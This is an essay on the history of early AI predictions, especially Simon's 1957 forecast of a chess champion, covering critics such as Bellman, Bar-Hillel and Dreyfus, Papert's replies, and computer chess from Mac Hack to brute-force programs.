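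The early programs provided little evidence that adding chess knowledge would be enough to produce a champion. The Los Alamos program had almost none beyond the rules and a simple evaluation function, Bernstein's program used chess knowledge to select moves, and the NSS program used it throughout. Yet Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves, in a comparison that Dreyfus quotes, judged that all three played "roughly the same quality of chess (mediocre)" and took roughly the same computing time. The comparison is rough, because the programs ran on different machines and played few games, and one used a smaller board. Still, if heuristics were going to make a computer champion within ten years, one would have hoped to see the program with the most elaborate heuristics play better than the others.

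Later experience also counts against the premise. More than 30 years after the first programs, the *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a discussion prepared for an AI conference, described an "unfortunate correlation between program speed and performance". Researchers could improve a program more dependably by making it faster than by trying to make it learn. McCarthy, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, likewise observed that chess programs capture some human abilities but rely on the limited effective branching of the game tree.

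The assumption that progress would continue at the same pace was less unreasonable, because the field was new, computers were improving quickly, and more researchers were joining. But the progress that impressed Simon was mostly a series of firsts, such as the first program to play a legal game and the first to beat a person. Such a list does not measure how much closer each step brought a program to the title. The Elo rating of playing strength, which would have allowed that measurement, was not yet in use, and a few games against weak opponents were not enough to plot a meaningful trend and extend it to 1967.

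Samuel's work offered the best way around the problem of writing down what masters know, because a chess program that learned from its own games might have discovered some of that knowledge itself. But Samuel's method needed a person to supply useful features, and nobody had a list for master chess comparable to his for checkers. It also needed many games, and chess games took much longer to play than checkers games. At eight minutes a move, Bernstein's program would have taken more than ten hours to play both sides of a 40-move game.

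## First replies from operations researchers and other scientists, 1958–1964

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, where Newell still worked, wrote to the society's journal soon after it printed the address. In 1953 Bellman had introduced dynamic programming, a way of finding the best series of decisions by working back from the last one. The journal received his letter on 20 March 1958 and printed it with a reply from Simon and Newell.

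### Bellman's letter and the reply

In *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) advised anyone who wanted to be a prophet with honour in his own time and country to follow the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." The name is probably a pun on the principle of optimality, the central rule of dynamic programming.

The serious point behind the joke is that a scientist who promises wonders gets attention at once and, if they don't arrive, can say they are merely late. Someone who says that machines will never do something gets little thanks for it, and looks foolish as soon as a machine does it. If audiences reward optimism in this way, a respected scientist's optimism is weaker evidence than it seems. But Simon gave up part of this protection by attaching a date to each of the four forecasts.

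Bellman also summarised the forecasts, in a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019). He described the psychology forecast as a prediction that most of the field would come to depend on computers. This is broader than Simon's forecast, since a psychologist can depend on a computer for statistics without stating a theory as a program.

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Reply*, understood Bellman to be calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each charge in turn. Whether a prediction comes true does not settle whether it was responsible, because a careful forecaster with good evidence is sometimes wrong and a reckless one is sometimes right. Nobody could know in 1958 whether the predictions were incorrect, with more than nine years to go, so the useful argument was about their evidence and wording.

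In the sentence that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, Bellman applied the word "irresponsible" to the claim that there were already machines that "think, that learn, and that create". He wanted a careful statement of what these words meant when applied to machines, and thought that without one Simon was spreading mysticism. The reply to this criticism was that the words meant exactly what they mean when applied to human behaviour.

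Simon and Newell's answer has some force, because if we say a student is thinking based on the proof the student found, it seems arbitrary not to say so of a program that found the same proof. But when we say that a person can think, we normally expect much more than proofs from one chapter of *Principia*, and the Logic Theorist could do nothing else. Bellman was asking how much of the word's ordinary meaning applied to machines. Their answer implies that all of it did, a stronger claim than their few working programs could support.

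As for sensationalism, Simon had told the banquet that he did not mean to shock anyone, and near the end he called his argument "my speculations". He closed the same paragraph, also reprinted by Acquisition Talk, by announcing that the way was open "to make the computer coextensive with the human mind". Most listeners probably remembered the second phrase better than the first.

### Mathematicians, chess players and psychologists

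In a June 1958 *Fortune* survey of applied mathematics, since retitled *This 1958 Fortune article introduced the world to John Nash*, Boehm (1958) reported that "most mathematicians scoff" at the idea of computers doing truly creative mathematics. He described Simon and Newell's theorem forecast as a guess.

Boehm's examples show why mathematicians might have scoffed. D. H. Lehmer had used a computer to list all the prime numbers below 46 million. Lehmer and H. S. Vandiver had also tested Fermat's conjecture that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. They had checked every prime value of n up to 4,000 but could not go much further, because each additional value took a fast computer an hour. This work was useful, but it consisted of looking for exceptions to statements that people had already made, and it produced no new theorem or general proof.

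Boehm presented the Logic Theorist as the exception and repeated its makers' favourite comparison, writing that an algorithmic program for the same job might take years on the fastest computer. That same summer, Hao Wang wrote an algorithmic program that did the job in minutes.

In a recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki, a strong chess player recalls laughing when he read about the program behind the chess forecast, because he saw nothing in it like the play needed even at master level. He also thought it unscientific to base such a prediction on a program that had never played a tournament game. He was writing much later and dates the talk to 1956, so his account is better evidence of what a chess player would object to than of what chess players said at the time.

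Some outsiders underrated the machines, but Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), seems to have overrated them. Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a later defence of AI research, has a section headed "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates".

Simon and Newell got their warmest reception from psychologists. In the summer of 1958 they directed a three-week course at RAND on simulating human thought, for 17 psychologists and three sociologists. Newell and Simon reported that December a "strong consensus" in the group that the technique had a promising future in psychology. By the end of the first week nearly everyone was determined to write a program with real psychological content and run it on JOHNNIAC. The staff privately thought this unrealistic, since students usually needed a semester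 to learn this kind of programming. About a third of the group were still working at one o'clock one morning in the final week.

Not every team finished, but one program simulated how a person guesses which of two events will come next, and another produced a grammatical English sentence. The participants agreed that programming languages of this kind were a natural way to state psychological theories precisely enough to test, though they did not claim that their own programs contained revolutionary theories.

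This was encouraging for the psychology forecast, but the organisers wrote the report and had chosen the participants from a much larger pool of applicants, who were presumably already interested. Agreeing that a method is promising also falls well short of expecting most theories in psychology to take that form within ten years.

### Could machines do it at all?

Mortimer Taube made the broadest attack of the period in *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961). Taube was best known for a document-indexing system, but he also had a doctorate in philosophy. According to Bardi's *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (2024), one of his main targets was the General Problem Solver, the program Newell, Shaw and Simon built after the Logic Theorist. It broke problems into subproblems and looked for ways to solve each one. Taube thought its abstract rules might work in controlled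 settings but had little to do with how people use context to solve problems.

Simon's side could reply with a study from MIT. Geoffrey Clarkson analysed how an investment trust officer chose securities and wrote a program along the lines of the General Problem Solver. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, published in *Fortune*, Burck (1964) reported that in several tests the program predicted the officer's choices down to the names and numbers of shares. Choosing investments is much closer than logic to the executive decisions Simon had discussed at the banquet. But Clarkson first had to study that particular job and write down its steps, so his success does not show that a general program could work them out itself.

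Taube also criticized the field's scientific standards. In a passage that Bardi quotes, he wrote that science becomes "indistinguishable from superstition" when scientists accept explanations merely because they could be true and nothing forbids them. He compared the field with alchemy and phrenology, and he worried that its promises would draw public money away from better uses.

This criticism fits Simon's claim about a "visible future", which had no deadline, much better than it fits the chess forecast. One could fairly call the chess forecast overconfident, but hardly superstitious.

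The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation, which had attracted researchers and money for longer than the projects at RAND and Carnegie. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he argued that high-quality translation without human help was an unreasonable goal. But he expected that commercial systems in which people and machines shared the work would appear soon.

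Two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) went further. He accepted that hardware, programming and the understanding of language had improved rapidly, but said that a small, growing minority thought machine translation had reached an impasse and needed a radically different approach. This minority believed that fully automatic translation would never match a qualified translator's work, even for scientific texts.

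Bar-Hillel's argument is directly relevant to Simon's forecasts because they relied on early progress continuing. Machine translation had also made early progress, but Bar-Hillel, a specialist in the field, now believed that more of the same would not be enough. He also refused to cite the increase in time and money spent on translation between 1950 and 1960 as evidence of success. Those figures measure effort, which can grow without bringing a field much closer to its goal.

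But Bar-Hillel broke Bellman's rule by saying "never", and modern translation software has made that prediction very hard to defend. He had better grounds for saying that the methods of 1962 had stopped making progress than for saying that no later method would succeed.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser doubted that machines would soon think as people do. In Burck's account, he gave three reasons: human thought develops as a person grows, it is bound up with emotion, and it serves many motives at once, whereas a program works only on the problem assigned to it. He did not think programmers could simply add multiple motives as another heuristic.

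This is a reasonable objection to calling a program a theory of human thought, but it has much less force against the chess forecast. A program does not need mixed motives to win a game and may do better without them.

### How long would it take?

Several researchers accepted that machines might eventually do what Simon described, but they did not accept that anyone could say when. John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge, whose talk had inspired Newell in 1954, agreed on this, though according to Burck they disagreed about almost everything else. They compared themselves to pioneers at the edge of a new continent who had tested their axes only on twigs. In principle they could cut down any tree, but a tree several miles around would take discouragingly long, and the continent might be two light-years across. But they had seen nothing like a river of molten lava, which would have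 shown them at once that their tools were useless.

Marvin Minsky of MIT was more hopeful but almost as careful at first. His survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, submitted in October 1960, reported that a few machines were proving theorems "of rather undistinguished character" and a few were playing games and occasionally beating their designers. Minsky nevertheless believed that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence, and "quite possibly" dominate, the era that was beginning. He then said that his purpose was not to guess about the future.

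Minsky also doubted on technical grounds that the path to human-level performance would be smooth. He argued that faster hardware alone could not be enough, because even a computer made of every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to search every possible chess game.

Minsky also saw a difficulty with hill-climbing, in which a program makes a small change, keeps it if the result is better, and tries again. This works well when small changes produce small improvements. In hard problems, he wrote, a small change usually makes either no difference or a large one, so the program can't tell which direction leads to improvement. He doubted that any one simple mechanism would be enough for a general problem solver and expected it to need many kinds, arranged in layers. If he was right, better heuristics of the same sort would not have been enough to turn the programs of 1957 into a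 chess champion.

By 1964 Minsky was willing to give dates. He told Burck that there might be a machine "with which we can carry on a reasonable conversation" in ten years, or in five if researchers worked hard, or never if they loafed. He also predicted that in 30 years computers would be smarter than people in many ways. These forecasts are looser than Simon's about chess, but they make explicit that the date depends on how much work people do.

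Arthur Samuel, who had more success programming games than anyone else, was cautious about chess. In 1964 he said that no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice, because chess is so much more complex than checkers and nobody had given it enough time or thought. He said a championship program would come "when, if, and as" someone built it. With three years left, this was a poor sign for the chess forecast, though Simon told *Fortune* that he stood by all four predictions.

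Samuel was even more doubtful about copying the brain. In support, Burck cited an estimate that duplicating all its cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. That total is about 100 million times too high for the brain Burck described, which had 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each and would cost roughly $10 billion at those prices. The cost would reach $1 quintillion only if every cell connected to every other. The real obstacle, as Samuel said, was that nobody knew how the cells were connected.

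Burck sorted all these people into camps, with Newell, Simon and Minsky under the heading "The optimistic extremists" and Samuel near the centre. Other journalists were blunter. In October 1961, Science News ran an article headlined *Electronic Computers Are Not "Think" Machines*.

### Preparing for more capable machines

Few of these respondents discussed what people should do if the forecasts came true. Minsky came closest when he mentioned popular warnings that people must restrain the machines before the machines overwhelm them. He thought that the first programs, though modest, justified "deep concern" as well as interest, but he did not propose any precautions.

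David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, made the most definite call for caution in a *Science* article that Burck summarised. They worried about people giving machines decisions that the machines were not intelligent enough to make. For example, a computer might plot a new highway's route from physical measurements without accounting for how ugly the result would be. Its neat answers could tempt officials to skip the value judgement. Military systems might also react so fast that the people nominally in charge had no time to decide.

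Neisser had a similar fear. He said that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He saw the danger in giving social, military and moral decisions to a machine that had shallow motives and could deal only with situations its programmer had foreseen. These warnings would have applied even if all four forecasts failed.

Burck considered the other possibility, that computers would become more intelligent than people, and concluded that the worry about handing over decisions would then be "academic", because the machines' judgements would be better too. This does not follow, because a machine could be better than any person at achieving a goal and still have the wrong goal. Johnson and Kobler had asked for restraint until people knew more clearly what they wanted from the machines.

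Burck granted that they had a valid point but thought their case one-sided. He expected competition to protect businesses, since a company that surrendered its judgement to a computer would be vulnerable to smarter rivals. This assumes that the computer would make worse decisions than the managers. If Simon was right about what computers would soon be able to do, competition would instead push companies to let computers decide.

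## Dreyfus's 1965 critique and Papert's answer

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964. RAND issued a written version in December 1965 as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Dreyfus complained that other philosophers were arguing about machines nobody had built. Some asked when we could fairly say that a robot indistinguishable from a person was thinking, and others insisted that no machine could love or make moral choices. He wanted to ask the more modest question of whether a digital computer could play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognise patterns. He opened with all four forecasts, which had two years left to run, because they gave him something to measure the field against.

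### Early success, then stagnation

Dreyfus thought that impressive early results in AI repeatedly led to large promises and then to unexpected difficulties. He found this in game playing, problem solving and translation. He admitted that pattern recognition had never had an easy early success, but he thought it was stuck too.

Dreyfus's main example was chess. The NSS program had played only five or six recorded games, all poor, and in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus knew of no improvement to it since. A newer program by Burton Bloom at MIT also played "a stupid game". Dreyfus wrote that, nine years after the Los Alamos program beat a beginner, the only advance seemed to be that machines now played badly on a full-sized board. Meanwhile, a Russian cyberneticist had called Simon's ten-year estimate "conservative", and Fred Gruenberger of RAND had proposed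 aiming for a program that could beat any human.

The child's victory was weak evidence about what computers can do, because it was one game against a program its makers had never finished. The lack of progress over several years was stronger evidence.

Dreyfus also collected forecasts that had already failed. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a program that proved theorems in geometry, had said in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. In 1957 Edwin Reifler had expected that within about two years a machine would be able to read a whole printed page.

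Defenders of the field could answer that it was still making progress, if any movement towards the goal counted. Dreyfus replied that by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. Bar-Hillel had made a similar point about machine translation, where researchers had solved many problems but only the easy ones. Dreyfus wanted to explain why this pattern of solving only the easy problems kept recurring.

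### Three abilities that programs lacked

His explanation was that people solve hard problems with three abilities that digital programs do not have.

He called the first fringe consciousness, meaning that people can be influenced by information they are not attending to. For example, we may notice a clock's ticking only when it stops. Dreyfus found a chess case in the transcript of a player thinking aloud. The player noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, then worked through the moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus called the second step "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. Simon explained the first step, finding the rook, as a rapid unconscious search guided by heuristics. Dreyfus asked why, if that search was so good, the player abandoned it for slow conscious calculation just when he reached the rook, and, if it was not good enough, what advantage there was in doing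 the same thing consciously. He concluded that cues from all over the board had made that area look interesting, without the player considering them one by one.

This argument is clever, but a quick, rough computation might pick out a few moves and a slower, more careful one might check them. Switching between the two would make sense because they do different jobs. Some chess programs already divided the work roughly this way.

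The second ability was telling what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its proofs in logic. They classed eight of its twelve rules as essential because those rules changed an expression a great deal. The other four made small changes, such as turning "F or Q" into "Q or F". The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored the small changes, then used the solution as a plan for the full proof. Dreyfus pointed out that the researchers had sorted the rules themselves before the program ran, and he thought the sorting was the part that took insight. If they gave that job to another program, that program would need its own way of telling what mattered, and so on without end.

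The third was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" might mean a mile away to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, but not to a child in a crowd. The phrase is inexact but clear enough for its purpose. Dreyfus borrowed a harder example from Bar-Hillel, in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen because they know how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel thought that no program could work this out, and that it was hopeless to supply a computer with everything people know.

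Dreyfus added that a computer would get caught in a circle, because each word helps to fix the meaning of the others. He saw the same circle in chess. Whether a piece is in danger may depend on whether there is a forced mate, and the definition of a forced mate may depend on which pieces are in danger.

### The four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas, according to how far they depended on these abilities:

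| Area | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
| II. Non-formal | Everyday language, riddles, recognising varied or distorted patterns | None |
| III. Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, theorems in decidable mathematics | Good |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess, go, theorems in undecidable mathematics | Slight |

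A branch of mathematics is decidable if an algorithm can settle every question in it, as with the propositional logic in the Logic Theorist's experiment. Chess falls in Area IV, and finding an important new theorem probably would too. Area IV has exact rules but too many possibilities to search, so Dreyfus thought programmers would have to rely on human judgement there. He thought Simon had wrongly taken success in Areas I and III as a sign of what would happen in Areas II and IV.

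This is why Dreyfus's title refers to alchemy. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this early success kept them trying to turn lead into gold for centuries.

Dreyfus did not want all the research to stop, and he suggested that people and computers work together. In chess, a player would find the interesting part of the board and a machine would count out the moves. He thought machines that were intelligent in their own right would have to come from some future nondigital device. He granted that a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle simulate the physics of a brain. But nobody knew the equations, and he thought that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long.

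### Did Simon mislead anyone about chess?

Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, became Dreyfus's fiercest opponent. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, quotes Papert's remarks at a RAND symposium in November 1966. When another speaker agreed with Dreyfus about people and computers working together, Papert protested "vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good". He also defended the chess forecast, which had a year left to run, as a reasonable statement of what researchers considered possible in the near future.

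Papert's full reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, is a draft dated January 1968, two months after the deadline. In it, Papert defends Simon's honesty and attacks Dreyfus's reasoning, often very rudely, but he does not argue that the chess forecast came true.

The dispute about honesty concerned an article that Simon published with Peter Simon in October 1962. Dreyfus said it announced a program for "highly creative" endgames and gave the impression that the chess forecast was nearly met. Papert replied that the article described a set of written rules, which Simon called a "program" by analogy, and not a computer program. Simon had shown that following the rules led to the winning moves in positions from chess books. The positions came from the middle game, and the rules worked by keeping the enemy king in check, which limits the replies. Papert counted four places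 where the article mentions the checks.

Dreyfus stood by his reading. He noted that the article's abstract left out the restriction to forced mates and contained a general conclusion about "successful problem solving". He had a point about the abstract, but Papert was right about the main charge, because a sweeping conclusion about how people think is not a claim that a computer champion was close.

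Dreyfus had also accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping silent about their program's defeats, but three pages later he quoted their judgment that the early programs played "mediocre" chess. Papert pointed out that this judgment dated from February 1963, only four months after the article that had supposedly misled everyone. Both men attributed the judgment to all three researchers, but Dreyfus's bibliography lists Newell as the only author, so it is better evidence of Newell's frankness than of Simon's. Dreyfus had also praised Newell for discussing the chess program's unsolved problems with "a candor rare in the field" in a December 1962 paper. The group did report its difficulties, though it may have been slow to do so.

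Papert also caught Dreyfus cutting a quotation short. Norbert Wiener had said in 1959 that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game, which was too generous. Dreyfus left out Wiener's remark in the next sentence that the machines would "commit absurdities" when they went wrong.

### Machine size, circles and illusions

Papert's more important objection was that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well a computer of a given size could play. He drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times their capacity might do.

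This was slightly unfair, because Dreyfus did write that only experiments could show how far the frontier would move with faster machines and better programs. But he did not develop the point, and in the next sentence he suggested that the boundary might be near.

Dreyfus distinguished checkers from chess on the ground that in checkers one can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at seven. Seven moves at each of 20 plies give about 80 million billion sequences (7^20). A computer that checked a million a second would need some 2,500 years to choose one move. If Dreyfus meant only that a program can sometimes follow a forced line that far, the same is true of chess. Checkers is much easier to search than chess, but this is a difference of degree, and Dreyfus needed a difference in kind to put the games in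 separate areas.

Papert answered the argument about circles with two equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

The values of x and y depend on each other, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Programmers also often define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of n, for instance, is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the definition works because it stops at zero. So the fact that meanings depend on each other does not show that a computer can't find them. These examples leave open how a computer would do it, and Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that dealt with speech or text.

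Dreyfus made a more embarrassing mistake about the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the short strokes at their ends. He took the illusion as a case of fringe consciousness and said that a machine scanning the figure point by point would find the lines equal. According to Papert, some real programs misjudged the lengths in the same direction as people do. A program has to examine the space around a line to identify it, and other marks there can distort the measurement.

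Papert also denied that the field had stagnated. He said Dreyfus relied almost entirely on early work collected in a 1963 anthology and missed the point of research on particular technical problems. For example, Dreyfus had contrasted the slow progress of page-reading machines with the moon programme's rapid advance. Papert replied that the moon programme had about 10,000 times the research budget, that the real difficulty with page readers was making them cheaper than typists, and that several dozen kinds were already on sale.

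### The pons asinorum

The two men also fought over a proof in elementary geometry. The *pons asinorum*, or bridge of asses, is the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The usual school proof draws an extra line from the top of the triangle to the base and compares the two halves. A shorter proof needs no extra line:

1. Let ABC be a triangle in which AB = AC.
2. Compare it with itself, reading the corners in the order A, C, B.
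3. AB matches AC, the angle at A matches itself, and AC matches AB.
4. Two sides and the angle between them are equal, so triangles ABC and ACB are congruent.
5. The angle at B therefore equals the angle at C.

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby wrote in a book review that Gelernter's program had discovered this proof and that the greatest mathematicians had missed it for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the proof went back to Pappus, around AD 300. He contrasted Ashby's excitement with how old and trivial the proof was, and concluded that the important theorem due by 1967 was still a long way off.

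Papert accused Dreyfus of quoting Ashby selectively. Dreyfus omitted a sentence in which Ashby said the proof was so simple that it would fit in about three lines. Ashby was praising its elegance, so it was unfair to suggest that he had tried to pass it off as the proof of a difficult theorem. But the full passage also makes Ashby look worse, because he went on to say that the discovery settled "forever" whether a machine could produce something new. Pappus already had the proof, so the discovery could not settle that question.

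According to Papert, no computer had found the proof. Minsky drew up some rules for proving theorems in geometry at a summer meeting at Dartmouth in 1956, and people tried them out by hand before anyone had written a program. To everyone's surprise, the rules led to the short proof. As the story spread, "Minsky's rules suggested" became "a computer invented". Gelernter used the rules in his program, which proved harder theorems, but he never mentioned this one in his papers. Dreyfus listed Gelernter's work in his bibliography but still repeated Ashby's mistake. He repeated it again in the 1992 edition of his book, although by then he had changed "triviality" to "simplicity".

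The proof was therefore old, as Dreyfus said, but Papert was right that Dreyfus had the story wrong. Neither version supports the prediction about theorems. At best, the episode resembled the Logic Theorist's proof of theorem 2.85, in that a few simple rules led to an elegant proof that nobody had written into them.

### Dreyfus loses to a program

While a follow-up paper by Dreyfus was in press, Papert arranged for him to play MacHack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. The newsletter SIGART printed the game with no comment except Dreyfus's statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

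Dreyfus protested that he had been reporting the facts of 1965, not making a prediction. The wording supports him, since he began the sentence with "Still" and mentioned that the championship was two years away. But he had also used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that the boundary was near. Papert argued that if MacHack was not a significant development, Dreyfus was only denying that computers would be superhuman, and had no business accusing researchers of self-delusion for hoping to match ordinary human ability. If it was significant, Papert argued, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed almost at once.

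That is hard to answer. The game is much weaker evidence about the chess championship prediction, because Dreyfus called himself "a rank amateur". MacHack won only a few games in the tournaments it entered. The result also doesn't show whether people use fringe consciousness to choose their moves.

Some of the program's admirers greatly overstated what its success showed. In October 1968 Donald Michie, a leading British researcher, wrote that machines could now play chess "at championship level", the kind of claim that Dreyfus had complained about.

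### Dates, symbols and digital computers

Dreyfus made at least three claims that are easy to confuse: the forecasts would not come true on time, programs built from explicit rules would not reach human intelligence, and no digital computer would reach it either.

Dreyfus was right that the predictions would not come true within ten years. In November 1967 no computer was near the chess title, and none had discovered an important theorem. But with only two years left, this was fairly safe to predict, and even Samuel, who was not a critic of the field, had been cautious about chess in 1964. Dreyfus also gave no date of his own for a computer champion, so nobody can compare his timing with Simon's.

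Dreyfus's doubts about explicit rules have held up well for Area II. By 1992 he was calling the attempt to build general intelligence from facts and rules a degenerating research programme, meaning one that starts well in a narrow field but stalls on problems its methods can't handle. Researchers had found it extremely hard to write down even the common sense needed to follow a children's story. He acknowledged that nobody had proved the approach impossible.

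Dreyfus argued in 1965 that rules of thumb would always discard some winning combinations, so there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. He conceded that this was only a practical objection for chess, and it proved a weak one because human champions miss winning combinations too. Deep Blue, which relied on an enormous search and an evaluation function that people had largely designed, only had to make fewer serious mistakes than Kasparov. Dreyfus may well have been right that masters do not think this way, but that did not mean a machine had to think as they do.

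Dreyfus's claim about all digital computers was wrong. He had written that significant progress in Areas II and IV must await machines "of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing prototype. The progress came from neural networks running on ordinary digital chips. These are programs with many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the outputs are good enough. They translate languages, recognise faces in bad photographs and can tell that a pen with a toy box in it is a playpen.

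These systems also show where Dreyfus's argument failed. He assumed that because a digital computer works in exact steps, it can use only facts that someone has spelled out exactly. But a network can let thousands of weak cues affect its output without storing any of them as a separate fact, which is similar to what he called the fringe of consciousness. Papert had seen the flaw in 1968, when he wrote that x can be perfectly definite as a symbol and still indefinite as a number.

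Dreyfus later welcomed neural networks and argued that a computer simulating one does not count as a machine that works by manipulating symbols. This distinction is reasonable, but he can use it to defend only his claim about explicit rules, because in 1965 he had also ruled out digital computers, and the simulations ran on them.

He was cautious about the networks as well. In 1992 he described a program that had taught itself backgammon over hundreds of thousands of games and played like a good tournament player. He called such learning a small step in the right direction, but said nobody had any idea how to make a network generalise as people do. He thought substantial progress highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

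Papert did not foresee this route either. He correctly expected an intelligent system to be large, but he thought it would need a great deal of knowledge and programming, and that the main obstacles were money and a shortage of talented people. He thought people who hoped intelligence would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines were romantics, at the opposite extreme from Dreyfus and just as mistaken.

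## Computer chess from 1957 to Deep Blue

When the ten years ended in November 1967, the best chess program was probably Mac Hack, the MIT program that had beaten Dreyfus. In its first tournament, the Massachusetts Amateur Championship in Boston that January, it lost four games and drew one. The tournament director, Benjamin Landey, wrote that it could "pull off a couple of pretty combinations" but was very weak in the endgame, and he classed it as a beginner. His report is reprinted in Chess for All Ages' *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (2017).

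### Mac Hack at the deadline

The US Chess Federation gave Mac Hack a provisional rating of 1,239 after that tournament. The rating rose to 1,338 by June and 1,493 later in the year. These are Elo ratings, which measure a player's strength from results. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76 per cent.

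This was respectable for a machine. Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, called Mac Hack the first chess program to play a creditable amateur tournament game and noted that it had won a trophy for class D players, near the bottom of the American scale. But the world champion, Tigran Petrosian, would have rated around 2,650. With a gap of 1,150 points, Mac Hack could have expected to score about one point in every 750 games against him.

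Mac Hack was also a fair test of the approach Simon and Newell had recommended. Greenblatt, a good player, gave the program some fifty rules of thumb from his own knowledge of chess, according to Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. It examined only about 10 positions a second, as *MacHack Attack* reports, or 1,800 in three minutes. Even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, that is enough to examine every move three plies deep but not four. So Mac Hack considered at most 15 moves at each of the first two plies and nine at each of the next two. It regularly reached five plies this way, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Mac Hack*, and followed captures further. It was also the first chess program with a transposition table, which stores the scores of positions so that the program can reuse them when a different order of moves leads to the same position.

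In April 1967, seven months before Newell and Simon's ten-year deadline, their colleague L. Stephen Coles lost to the chess program Mac Hack. He told them about the program in a memorandum called "Chess at Carnegie Tech", which the Chess Programming Wiki lists.

### Levy's bet

In August 1968, nine months after the deadline, John McCarthy played a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh against David Levy, the Scottish champion. McCarthy lost, and said a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Their host, Donald Michie, took half of the bet. Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California later joined in, more than doubling the stake.

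This was another ten-year forecast by leading researchers, but with a much easier target. Levy became an international master, the title below grandmaster, and many players could beat him.

For several years the bet looked very safe. In 1973 Levy wrote that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". His confidence began to slip the next year at a tournament in Stockholm. While commenting on a game between programs, he told the audience he would be very surprised if one of them gave up a piece for a lasting advantage in position, and the program then did so. Levy described this in a 1979 interview with *Omni* magazine, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*.

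David Levy played his first formal match against a program, Northwestern University's Chess 4.5, in April 1977, and he prepared for its habits. He knew it tended to exchange knights in a certain opening because this left Black with an isolated pawn, which is usually a weakness but didn't matter there. So he played a slightly inferior move to take the program out of its stored openings, and it exchanged the knights as he had hoped.

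The deciding match came in Toronto in August and September 1978, against Chess 4.7. Levy won 3½–1½, but admitted in *The Spectator* soon afterwards that it had been far harder than he had dreamed possible when he made the bet (Levy 1978). In the first game he misjudged a sacrifice and the program reached an ending three pawns ahead, but he managed to draw. He won the next two by "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully" until the program weakened its own position. Needing only half a point more, he tried to out-calculate it in the fourth game and lost. He went back to doing nothing in the fifth and won.

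Levy's method worked because chess programs had a weakness he called the horizon effect. Suppose a program searches four moves ahead and finds that it must lose a knight. If giving up a pawn would delay that loss to the fifth move, beyond its search, the program gives up the pawn and later loses the knight anyway. A human player who avoids complications and plans further ahead than the program can search will often get a good position without attacking.

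After winning the bet, Levy wrote in *The Spectator* that the world champion might well be a program "within a decade or two", which turned out to be right. In the *Omni* interview he said he would have called the idea nonsense ten years earlier, but was now absolutely sure of it. He expected the best players to lose to "sheer force of computer power", and was sorry about this because a champion that examined only a few moves intelligently would have been an advance in artificial intelligence.

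### The turn to brute force

The Northwestern programs that worried Levy no longer used the selective search Simon was counting on. Early versions had used it, and Chess 3.6 played at about the level of a weak club player. David Slate and Larry Atkin abandoned selective search in 1973, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*. From then on, their program examined every legal move to a certain depth, with alpha-beta pruning to save work.

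Other programmers also found it better to examine every move than to guess which ones to ignore. Blitz, for example, used a quick evaluation to discard some moves in every position, but the time this saved was often not worth the risk of discarding a good move. When its programmers got access to a Cray supercomputer, they switched to examining every move, and Cray Blitz won the world computer championship in 1983. Deciding which moves to ignore also takes time that a program could use to look at more positions.

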